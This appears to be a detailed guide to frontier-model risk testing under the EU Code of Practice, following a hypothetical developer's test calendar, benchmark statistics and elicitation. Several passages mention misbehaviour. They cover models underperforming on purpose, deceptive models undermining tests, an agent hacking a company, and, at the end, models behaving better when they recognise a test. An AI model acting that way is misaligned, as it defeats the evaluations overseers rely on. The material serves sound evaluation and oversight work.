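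This is stronger evidence if the experts chose the right bottleneck. Suppose they decide that would-be bioterrorists mainly lack ideas, and the model produces no good ones. It might still help someone carry out an idea they already have. Attackers can also combine models, using one for planning and another for the practical details, so two models that each pass the test could be dangerous together.

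A **threat simulation assessment** recreates a large part of the scenario. For biological weapons, this might be a human uplift study in which novices attempt a harmless version of the laboratory work. For cyber offence, an agent might attempt a complete attack on a test network. These are the most direct tests available, but they are extremely resource-intensive.

Even a simulation can understate or overstate the risk. A study with too few participants may miss a real effect, but the organisers also give their novices a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to find alone. The Forum suggests running such studies periodically to gauge the risk from AI models in general, instead of repeating them for every release. That saves money, but the results will go out of date quickly if models keep improving at their present rate.

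A developer can usually start with a simple comparison between its model and one that has already proved safe, and move to more demanding tests only if the comparison can't rule out danger. The most capable model in the world will often need those further tests, because no equally capable model has already proved safe.

Outsiders may find the results hard to compare, whichever approach a company chooses. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that developers' biological tests differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats. A company that wants a regulator to understand its results should include at least one public benchmark that its rivals also use.

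### Adding tests of harmful behaviour

All three approaches concentrate on what a model can do, but its propensities also affect the risk. A less capable model that readily helps criminals may do more harm than a more capable one that refuses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the framework with the early warnings only half marks for monitoring risk, because that framework tracked little besides capabilities.

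*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes that regulators use capability benchmarks together with safety benchmarks to decide which models should count as systemic risks under EU law. Safety benchmarks measure how often a model produces harmful output or behaves dangerously. An outside expert wrote the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

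Vanschoren proposes screening models in two steps to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would take cheap capability tests, plus efficient checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set threshold and showed no warning signs would normally need no further testing. The others, along with any model meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would take detailed safety tests. An expert group would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests updating the benchmarks every six months.

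The proposal would catch some models that a compute threshold misses. But safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks, and Vanschoren acknowledges that many cover only a narrow topic or use unreliable questions written by AI. A good score may also show only that the model refuses when asked directly, and refusals won't stop an attacker who can remove the safeguards. A developer like Dunmore can treat a bad safety score as a reason to investigate, but should still run capability tests on models that score well.

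### When to test

A company that tests only before release may find a serious problem after it has already set the launch date and spent the training money. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting before training, with a structured argument that the training run itself will be acceptably safe. The argument would cover the abilities the developer expects the model to have, the developer's security, and its testing plans. Developers already spend months planning a big training run, so this adds little work.

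Once training begins, the Code requires light tests at **trigger points**, which the company has to choose and justify in its framework. These tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standard of rigour. A trigger point might be:

- an amount of training compute, since more training usually brings more ability;
- a date, in case abilities grow between the other triggers;
- a stage of development, such as the end of training;
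- more computing power for each answer, which gives the model longer to work on a problem;
- a new tool, such as a web browser or the ability to run its own programs;
- access for a new group of users.

Tools deserve particular attention because a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it counts as a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's preliminary guidance on AI agents. Developers are more likely to overlook changes in access than changes in tools. GovAI found that biological tests have focused on ordinary public release and less consistently covered trusted-access programmes, which give vetted users special access. Those users may face fewer restrictions than the public, so tests of the public version don't show whether their version is safe.

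The company does the full assessment before release and has to repeat it whenever it has good reason to think its original case for safety no longer holds, for example after further training, a serious incident, or the discovery of a much better test. If the company is changing the model on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

The Code also requires an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models. Exceptions include models that haven't changed and models due to be followed by a more capable one within a month. Six months is longer than the doubling time the UK's institute measured for hacking tasks, so dates alone are a poor basis for a test calendar.

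### Models that stay inside the company

A small-time criminal usually can't misuse a model until its developer releases it, so the Frontier Model Forum thinks testing for that kind of misuse can wait until launch is near. Testing for other dangers has to start earlier because they can arise before release. A model that acts on its own may do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, as the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face did. A deceptive model could undermine the tests, and a foreign intelligence service could steal an unreleased model and use it.

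The Code defines "use" to include a developer's own use. A company may continue to develop or use a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must also describe any part the model plays in building, overseeing or testing other models.

The Code is weaker on timing, because the only fixed deadline for a first full assessment is release. A company could use a model to write its software for eight months and run only light tests, unless one of them gave a worrying result. A careful developer would finish its loss-of-control tests by the first day of internal use.

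### Dunmore's test calendar

Dunmore expects to use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train D4, at a steady 5 × 10²⁴ a week. D4 will be its first model above the EU's threshold, and Dunmore notifies the Commission on the day training starts. As a signatory to the Code, it then has four weeks to finalise its safety framework, including its tiers and trigger points. Training will be only a third complete by then, so Dunmore wrote most of the framework beforehand.

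| Time | Trigger | Planned tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 1 | Decision to train | Assess the risks of the run, write scenarios and collect baselines from D3 |
| End of week 2 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Measure how well D4 predicts technical text, and give partial credit on hard tasks |
| End of week 4 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Run light tests for all four risks |
| End of week 8 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Repeat the light tests |
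| End of week 12 | Training ends | Repeat the light tests |
| Week 14 | Staff start using D4 as a coding agent | Finish loss-of-control and cyber tests with the same tools before access begins |
| Weeks 16–19 | Release version ready | Carry out the full assessment |
| Week 22 | Release | Send the model report to the AI Office |
| Every six months | Date | Update the assessment and report |
| Any time after release | New tool, further training or serious incident | Repeat the full assessment, before release if the change is deliberate |

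The week 2 tests are different because a half-trained model often can't follow instructions well enough to take an ordinary benchmark. Testers can still measure how accurately it predicts the next word in scientific papers, and an unusual improvement is an early warning.

At week 4, D4 solves five of the forty networks. Dunmore expects nine at week 8 and gets thirteen, one more than the alert line. The testers rerun the test and check the software for errors, but the result stands. (They would also have investigated a suspiciously low score, since a fault in the test or a model that underperforms on purpose could produce one.)

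Thirteen is well short of the tier of twenty, but D4 gained eight networks from one doubling of compute, twice what Dunmore assumed. The last four weeks will increase total compute by another 50%, a little over half a doubling. If the trend continues, D4 will solve about eighteen networks by the end of training, and perhaps twenty-two once users have learned to get more out of it.

Under Measure 4.2, a company that can foresee a risk soon becoming unacceptable has to act before going on. Dunmore saves its progress and pauses training for a week. It strengthens the protection of D4's weights, limits access to a short list of staff and cancels the coding trial. It also starts building filters to block requests for help with attacks. When training resumes, testers run the light cyber tests every week, while outside specialists carry out a bottleneck assessment on the week 8 version. They check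 whether D4 can stay hidden from a human defender, which the forty networks barely test, and find that it usually can.

In the full assessment, D4 solves twenty-one networks, so it has reached the tier. Dunmore applies the protections in its framework, assesses the risks again with those protections in place, and releases D4 three weeks late to a small group of vetted customers. Without the alert line, Dunmore would have carried on as normal at week 8 and discovered during the full assessment, shortly before launch, that it had no suitable filters.

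If D4's progress had stalled at thirteen, Dunmore would have wasted a week of very expensive computing time on a false alarm. Any margin wide enough to be useful will produce some false alarms, and managers will be tempted to move the line after the first one. Dunmore should agree in advance who can change it and what evidence they need.

### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Six months later, Dunmore wants to sell D4 Mini, a smaller and cheaper version. Repeating every test on a weaker model would be wasteful, so the Code relaxes some duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model. In effect, it accepts a comparison of the two models' capabilities as evidence of safety.

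Dunmore first needs a safe reference model, and D4 qualifies. Such a model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Dunmore must also know the model thoroughly, which usually rules out a competitor's product.

D4 Mini then has to meet three conditions for each risk. First, Dunmore must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, D4 Mini must score no higher than D4 on up-to-date benchmarks of general ability and of the ability behind that risk. Negligible margins of error and minor gains that add no material risk are allowed. Third, Dunmore must know of no other difference, such as a weaker safeguard, that could make D4 Mini materially more dangerous.

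Suppose D4 Mini solves eight networks where D4 solved twenty-one, but scores 55% on a biology benchmark where D4 scored 51%. If it also scores lower on general ability and meets the other conditions, it can have the exemption for cyber offence, but it can have the one for biological weapons only if Dunmore shows that the four extra points add no material risk.

An exempt model doesn't need independent outside evaluation before release, or free access for outside evaluators afterwards. If it qualifies for the exemption on every identified risk, it doesn't need the six-monthly updates either. Dunmore still has to assess D4 Mini before release and justify the exemption in its report. If D4 later loses its status as a safe reference model, Dunmore has six months to find another one or meet all the requirements it skipped.

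The exemption gives companies a reason to want low scores. A developer could choose benchmarks on which both models score almost 100%, or make little effort to bring out the new model's abilities. Outside evaluators would be well placed to notice this, but the exemption removes the requirement to use them. The condition about known differences also gives companies a reason not to look hard for differences.

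A company might also try to use each exempt model as the reference for the next. If each model scored one point higher than the last, ten releases would add ten points without an outside evaluation. The rule that a reference model must have completed the full assessment seems to prevent this, because an exempt model has skipped part of it. But a company could argue that the exempt model completed every part that applied to it, and the AI Office would do well to rule out that argument explicitly.

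*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible. An honest company can do much of this now. Before testing D4 Mini, Dunmore could name its benchmarks and the largest gap from D4 that it will call negligible. It could also give both models the same tools and effort, and compare every later small model with D4 itself. If the scores are too noisy to separate the two models, the Code's requirement for a wide safety margin counts against the exemption.

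## How can a benchmark score be made trustworthy?

Besides the forty simulated networks, Dunmore gives D4 a written test for biological-weapons risk. Each of its 200 questions describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong, and the model has to work out why. Specialists average 65%, so Dunmore set its risk tier at 65%. D4 scores 60%. Dunmore's managers would like to conclude that D4 is below the tier and move on.

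Whether they can depends on how Dunmore built and ran the test. As Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out, a developer who calls a new model safer than the last one means that it did better on a set of tests somebody wrote. The claim can't be sounder than those tests. D4's 60% could come from a model whose real ability is 50%, or from one that is already as good as the specialists.

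### The Code's three standards

The light tests during training can be fairly rough. For the full assessment, the European Commission's Code of Practice holds tests to three standards.

**Internal validity** means that a result is as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of methodological flaws that could undermine it. The Code suggests many ways to show this. A company can use enough questions, and calculate how easily chance could explain a result and how likely the test was to detect a real difference. It can keep test questions out of the training data, repeat the test under varied conditions, and review what the model did. If people mark the answers, the company can hide from them which model wrote each one and report how often they agreed.

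**External validity** means that a result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can support external validity by using varied test environments and documenting how they differ from the real world. Dunmore's questions, for example, contain every fact needed to find the fault, whereas a real novice might send a blurred photograph and forget to mention the step he got wrong.

**Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The most direct way to prove it is to have an outside group repeat the test. A company can also securely share its data, code and methods with the AI Office, or use public tools and technical standards.

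A test can meet one standard, such as reproducibility, and fail another, such as accuracy. If the answer key contains mistakes, everyone who repeats the test will get the same wrong score.

The Code doesn't explain step by step how to run such a test, but two voluntary government guides do. The US standards agency published a draft, known as AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March and appears not to have issued a final version by early December. It has since published a draft on human uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current name for AI.)

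The other guide, *Best Practice* (July 2026), comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. The guide builds on NIST's draft. It is written for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, but a developer can follow the same steps.

### Deciding what to measure

Evaluators should decide why they are testing before they choose a test. Dunmore wants to know whether D4 could help a novice get past the failures that would normally stop them. Dunmore defines the ability this requires as finding the fault in a failed procedure from a written description, since "knowledge of biology" would be too vague. Dunmore also notes that the test leaves out photographs and follow-up questions.

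The benchmark then has to measure that ability, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that it measure nothing else. If D4 has to give its answers in a strict format and is bad at formatting, it will get a low score even if it is good at biology.

The International Network advises evaluators to read some of the questions and check that they are varied and neither too easy nor too hard. Two hundred questions about the same three procedures would reveal little about the rest of laboratory work. The human comparison needs the same care, because if the specialists' 65% came from five colleagues of the test's author, Dunmore's tier depends on those five people's scores.

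Automatic marking is cheap, but evaluators who use it may be tempted to measure whatever a computer can mark. Dunmore could turn its test into multiple choice and mark it in seconds, but the test would then be less realistic, because a novice with a failed experiment doesn't have a list of four explanations that is sure to include the right one.

Eighteen civil rights and civil society organisations think NIST's draft is weakest at this stage. One of them, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), applied the draft to language models that recommend homes, to test whether they steered buyers by race. In NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the groups argue that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if nobody made them an objective. They want explicit tests for unequal treatment and unequal outcomes when a model will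 be used in fields such as housing, lending or employment. They also want NIST to help create public benchmarks for those fields.

NIST can't require any of this through a voluntary guide, and its draft mainly covers what models can do, whereas discrimination mostly depends on what they tend to do. But the groups are right that no amount of later care can fix a test that measures the wrong thing. A company buying a tool to shortlist job applicants would learn more from the tests the groups describe than from a benchmark of general ability. NIST said in advance that it didn't plan to publish the comments, and it appears not to have replied to them publicly. The network's July guide leaves out tests of what models tend to do.

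### Settings

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers run it. More reasoning effort, which lets the model work longer before it answers, usually raises both the score and the cost. The score can also depend on whether testers leave the safeguards on. Even if they set the randomness in the model's choice of words to zero, its answers will still vary a little, for example because of how the provider's computers group requests together.

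Outside evaluators face a further problem because companies that host the same model may serve it differently. Some compress it to save money, which can weaken it. The International Network suggests running a few questions first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores. A large gap may mean the evaluator is testing a weakened copy.

Every model should always be marked the same way, but the instructions can differ. If Dunmore wants to know which of two models works better with its standard customer instructions, it should give both models those instructions. If it wants to know the most that each model can do, it should give each one the instructions that suit it best.

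Testers usually try several versions of the instructions, and they should do so on different questions from those used for the final score. The network describes ignoring this rule as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Suppose Dunmore tried twenty sets of instructions on its 200 final questions and reported the highest score. Even if all twenty were equally good, that score could be several points above the average by chance.

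As a starting point, the network suggests using two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for adjusting the settings, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that absolute numbers usually matter more. Dunmore has 1,000 troubleshooting questions, so it has 200 for the final test. The same split of its forty networks would leave about ten, which is far too few, so Dunmore builds separate practice networks.

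### Marking the answers

D4 writes its explanations in ordinary prose, so a simple program can't mark them. Like many developers, Dunmore uses a second language model as the judge and gives it a detailed marking scheme. The network recommends checking such judges against human markers on a representative sample.

Small errors by the judge can matter a great deal near a tier. Suppose Dunmore's judge fails 10% of the correct answers and passes 4% of the incorrect ones. A model that was right 65% of the time would then score:

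0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.04 = 0.60

D4 could therefore be level with the specialists despite scoring 60%. More questions wouldn't help, because the judge would mark those too harshly as well. Dunmore has two biologists mark a hundred answers from the practice questions without seeing the judge's marks, and rewrites the marking scheme until the biologists and the judge mostly agree.

NFHA used automated scoring in its housing study too, but its staff had to check the raw data by hand to find invented content and faulty instruction templates that the scoring had missed. NFHA also worried that the owner of a judge model might withdraw the model, which would break the test. A company that uses somebody else's model as a judge should choose a replacement early and have both models score the same answers while both are available.

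### Leaked questions and blind tests

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and benchmark questions end up in that text too, a problem evaluators call **contamination**. A model trained on a question may have memorized the answer without being able to solve similar problems.

Suppose that D4 can really solve half of all troubleshooting questions, but that forty of the 200 questions have leaked and it has memorized their answers. It gets those forty right and half of the other 160, so it scores 120 out of 200, which is again 60%.

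A leak from a benchmark that tests a dangerous ability makes the model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer may add unnecessary protections. A leak from a safety benchmark is worse, since the model might refuse requests it has seen before but comply with new ones. Leaks can also distort the comparison behind the Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption. If D4 had seen the questions and D4 Mini hadn't, D4's inflated score would make D4 Mini look weaker relative to D4 than it is.

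The Code mentions canary strings as one precaution. A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's author puts in the test files. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This method fails when somebody copies the questions without the string. A developer can also check for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If the model does much worse on the new questions, the old ones have probably leaked.

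The surest protection is to keep the questions secret. In summer 2026 NIST started a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. The programme will grow in four phases, and NIST has warned against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), so it falls far short of covering Dunmore's list of risks.

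Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on. A wrong answer in the key, which users of a public benchmark would eventually notice, may survive for years in a secret one.

One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a Google benchmark of tasks that people find easy, has 544 questions, of which 112 are public. Outsiders can judge the quality of the questions from the sample, while the rest stay out of training data. Dunmore could do this with its own questions, as long as the published ones wouldn't help an attacker.

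### Trial runs and transcripts

Testers should start with a small trial run and read the transcripts, the full records of what the model received and did. Many faults don't show up in an average score but are often obvious in a transcript.

Dunmore's trial run on practice questions revealed two faults, which it fixed before the final run: D4 refused to answer some questions and ran out of space partway through others. If Dunmore had skipped the trial run, D4 would still have got 120 questions right and eighty wrong, but the transcripts would have shown that fourteen of the eighty were refusals and another six ran out of space. Those twenty failures don't measure D4's ability in biology. If it could have solved twelve of them, its true score would have been 66%, just above the tier.

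A tester who discovers such a fault afterwards can repeat the 20 spoiled questions, or all 200. She shouldn't repeat all 80 failures, because the model would get a second chance at every mistake and its score could only rise.

Testers should read transcripts of surprising successes as well, since a model may have cheated, for example by finding the answers online. If there are thousands of transcripts, they can search for refusals by keyword or use another language model to flag odd behaviour. They need to check a sample of that model's flags by hand, just as they would check a judge's marks.

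### How much of a score is luck?

Dunmore has now dealt with the flaws it could find, so its 60% is an honest count. But a different set of 200 questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* independent questions, it is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

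About 95% of the time, the true rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. For D4, this gives an interval from about 53% to 67%. This interval includes the 65% tier, so the test can't rule out that D4 has reached the tier.

Dunmore's questions aren't really independent either. They come in groups of five, each about a single failed experiment, and a model that understands the experiment tends to get several of the five right. If the correlation within groups is 0.3, the standard error grows by this factor:

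√(1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3) ≈ 1.48

Accounting for the grouping raises the standard error from 3.5 points to about 5.1 and widens the interval to 50% to 70%. Dunmore's 200 questions provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, so a report that left out the grouping would overstate the test's precision.

A larger test would give a more precise score, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. If D4's true rate is 60%, Dunmore would need more than 700 independent questions for an 80% chance of ruling out 65%. It has 1,000 questions but used almost 800 to adjust the settings. It would have done better to keep 750 for the final test. It can't move them back now because it has already adjusted the settings to suit them. Testers should therefore calculate the size of the final test before they begin.

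Scores on the forty networks are even noisier. D4 solved thirteen at week 8, which gives an interval of roughly seven to nineteen, and the alert line was twelve. Dunmore was right to act, but it would have been wrong to relax if D4 had solved eleven. Dunmore could have been confident that the true figure was below twelve only if D4 had solved about seven or fewer.

Comparisons between models can be more precise, because both models answer the same questions. Suppose the biology benchmark on which D4 Mini scored 55% and D4 scored 51% has 200 independent questions. If Dunmore treats the scores as results from two separate tests, the four-point difference has a standard error of about five points, so it could easily be luck. But suppose the models disagree on only fourteen questions, with D4 Mini getting eleven right and D4 the other three. The standard error is then about 1.9 points, and the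 interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 7.6 points. D4 Mini is probably a little better at this kind of biology, and Dunmore can't dismiss the gap as noise when it applies for the exemption.

### These questions, or questions like them?

All these calculations treat the test as a sample from a larger set of possible questions, but sometimes a company only wants to know how a model does on one fixed test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report also known as NIST AI 800-3, calls performance on the fixed test **benchmark accuracy** and performance on all similar questions **generalised accuracy**.

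Repeating questions reduces the uncertainty that comes from randomness in a model's answers, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose D4 takes 200 independent questions five times and gets the same 120 right each time. Its benchmark accuracy is 60%, with almost no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy is still uncertain by the same 3.5 points as before, since it might have done better or worse on 200 other questions. If D4 instead has a 60% chance on every question at every try, its 1,000 attempts are independent, and the standard error falls to about 1.5 points on either measure.

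Keller and colleagues recommend a type of statistical model that handles both kinds of luck, called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* that a given AI model answers a given question correctly follows this formula:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The left side converts a chance between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value. Each AI model has one ability, and each question has one difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The difficulties follow a bell curve, and a computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *p* over the questions in the test, while generalised accuracy is the average of *p* over the whole bell curve of difficulties.

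The NIST team tested their approach on 22 leading models using the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to the agency's summary, *New Report*, the approach gave much the same estimates of generalised accuracy as a simple average, but with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In those cases, one model did better on the test, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that it is better at that kind of question.

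The method also estimated how difficult each question was for the models. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, chemistry was especially difficult. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Either different questions are hard for people and for AI models, or the labels were wrong. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that a model that fails the "easy" questions will also fail the "hard" ones.

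The narrower intervals depend on more assumptions, including that the questions resemble a fair sample. No formula can correct for bias if a company picked questions it knew its model would fail. If the questions are a fair sample, generalised accuracy is the right measure for a risk tier, because criminals won't limit themselves to Dunmore's 200 experiments. Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether a software update has changed a model's results on a standard test.

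### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average also hides how reliable a model is. A model with a 90% chance of succeeding on each independent try will succeed ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). If it worked unsupervised on ten customers' accounts, it would probably make a mistake on at least one.

For a dangerous ability, the same arithmetic favours the attacker. A model that succeeds on 10% of its tries will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time, and a criminal who can retry freely may need only one success. Developers should therefore report how often a model succeeds at least once in several tries when they test for misuse, and how often it succeeds on every try when they test anything that must not fail.

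Safeguards belong in the second group, and a safeguard can pass every test and still have a significant failure rate. Suppose testers send 300 dangerous requests and the safeguard blocks them all. If its true failure rate were 1%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the test can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million dangerous requests. As a rough rule, *n* tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such tests. The tests must also be independent, and 300 rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300.

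*Humanity's First Exam* tested 18 current models for consistency as well as ability. Its questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Given several tries, the models could solve nearly every question, but they often failed when the same question was repeated or slightly changed. Most of the inconsistency involved basic visual perception, where extra thinking time helped little. Even a low error rate adds up when a model must get every variant right. A model with an independent 97% chance on each of four variants would get the whole family right 89% of the time, or 78% if it had to be right on both of two tries at each variant.

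Princeton researchers' main objection to NIST's draft concerned reliability. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five tries at each task. Accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability had barely improved, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Of two models with the same accuracy, one might always fail the same tasks, so its owner could avoid using it for them, while the other failed on different tasks each time.

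The researchers objected that the draft treated the number of tries mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, vary the wording and conditions of each task, and have evaluators report the worst failures along with the average. They called their findings preliminary and had used only a few benchmarks. NIST appears not to have answered them publicly. The International Network's July guide recommends several tries per question but still advises evaluators to balance the number against their budget.

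The Princeton proposal makes most sense for safeguards and unsupervised agents. If a developer only wants to show that a weak model is far below a tier, running every question five times may waste money.

The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark's answer key distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. On τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, a model that confidently gave the right answer looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When they used only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent seemed better at predicting its own failures.

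### Reporting the result

By February 2026 the International Network's members had agreed that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.) Dunmore's finding might read:

> D4 correctly explained 60% of 200 failed laboratory procedures. Its true rate is probably between 50% and 70%, a range that allows for chance and for some questions being related. Specialists average 65%, which falls within that range, so this test does not show that D4 is below their level.

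The managers won't like the last sentence, but a regulator could infer it from the other three. Dunmore can now either run a bigger test or treat D4 as having reached the tier and apply the protections.

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's testing institute suggests that evaluators with limited resources first ask what results would change the next step. A more precise score isn't worth hundreds of new questions if Dunmore would put the biological protections on D4 anyway, but it probably is if the protections would keep D4 from thousands of legitimate biologists.

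### When a benchmark wears out

Even a well-made test stops being useful once models get almost everything right. Evaluators call such a test **saturated** because it can no longer separate good models from better ones. The International Network advises anyone testing frontier models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark.

A very high score on a test of a dangerous ability shows that the model has the ability, but not how far it extends beyond the test. Two models that both score 97% may differ greatly in how well they handle harder problems. The last few errors may also be due to faulty questions.

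Dunmore's forty networks are also on their way to being too easy. D4 solved five of them at week 4 and twenty-one in the full assessment about three months later. If Dunmore waits until a model solves all forty before it builds harder ones, it will have no way to measure that model. It should start building them now, and run D4 on both the old networks and the new ones so that it can tell whether a later model's lower score means a weaker model or harder networks.

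## How can testers find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold?

When Dunmore begins D4's full assessment, the model breaks through only sixteen of the forty simulated networks. The trend in the light tests had pointed to about eighteen, and the threshold for the risk tier is twenty. D4 may be weaker than Dunmore expected. But the testers may also have given it too little time, poor tools or confusing instructions, in which case a patient criminal could get more out of it than they did.

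A model that passes a fair test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may still have it, for example if it was given poor tools or too little time. Before testers trust a low score, they therefore use **elicitation**, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do.

### Bringing out the full ability

Dunmore's testers make one change at a time, and keep each change when they move on to the next:

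| Change | Networks solved, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| None: release version with the settings of the light tests | 16 |
| Use the version with the fewest safeguards | 18 |
| Allow four times as long for each network | 19 |
| Add professional security software | 20 |
| Rewrite the instructions | 21 |
| Train a copy further on practice networks | 21 |

If the testers had stopped after the test in the first row, Dunmore would have reported that the model fell four networks short of the tier. A gain of one network could be luck, but a gain of five on the same forty networks is less likely to be.

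The release version had refused to attack two of the networks. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions without refusing. Appendix 3.4 of the Code says that testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise, they may conclude that a model can't do a task when it is only refusing to.

Extra computing lets a model think longer, work longer on a task, or try again. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies' published tests. It found that OpenAI gave its model twelve attempts at hacking challenges, while Google DeepMind allowed between ten and fifty.

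What a model can do also depends on its tools. With a terminal, for example, it can run a command and read the result instead of having to predict it. Testers also write **scaffolding**, a program around the model that stores its notes, feeds results back to it and prompts it to continue.

Wrong advice in a model's instructions can sharply lower its test score. Google DeepMind researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro plausible but wrong advice on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Its pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, according to EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026). Warning the model to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss. The experiment covered one model and deliberately bad advice, but a tester who accidentally puts a wrong hint in the instructions could do similar damage.

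The last step, extra training, is the most expensive. Dunmore trains a copy of D4 on its practice networks, never on the forty it uses for the score. The training doesn't raise the score, which suggests that the earlier steps had already brought out most of what D4 can do.

Only three of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's comparison (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported any elicitation. The other five may have done some without saying so, but readers of their reports can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or weak testing. OpenAI's report named several techniques without specifying which tests used each one. A developer can avoid that problem by recording the set-up next to every score, as in Dunmore's table.

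### How much effort is enough?

Testers could keep improving their set-up for months, so they need some idea of when to stop. Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, and it sets two minimum standards.

Testers must be able to get at least as much out of the model as the misusers in the company's own risk scenarios could. The ransom gang in Dunmore's scenario can keep trying for weeks and copy techniques published by more skilled people. It can't train D4 further because Dunmore doesn't release the weights. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could, so Dunmore needs the last row of its table for that scenario. A developer that publishes its weights needs that row for almost every scenario.

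Tests must also match the way customers will probably use the model. If Dunmore plans to sell D4 as a coding agent, it has to test D4 with a coding agent's tools. It also has to test uses that it hasn't planned but knows about from similar models, unless it can rule them out for D4. For example, some customers have connected D3 to their email, so Dunmore should assume that they will connect D4 too.

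The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, which matches the four weeks in Dunmore's calendar. It also calls for enough computing power for repeated runs, and engineers who can find the bugs and refusals that lower scores.

A company can't tell from either yardstick when it has found everything. In practice, testers treat it as a good sign when further changes stop raising the score. Dunmore still keeps its margin of four networks to allow for tricks that users discover later. But the sign is worthless if the model is deliberately underperforming.

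### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave better when they are being tested. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that wrote this during evaluations.

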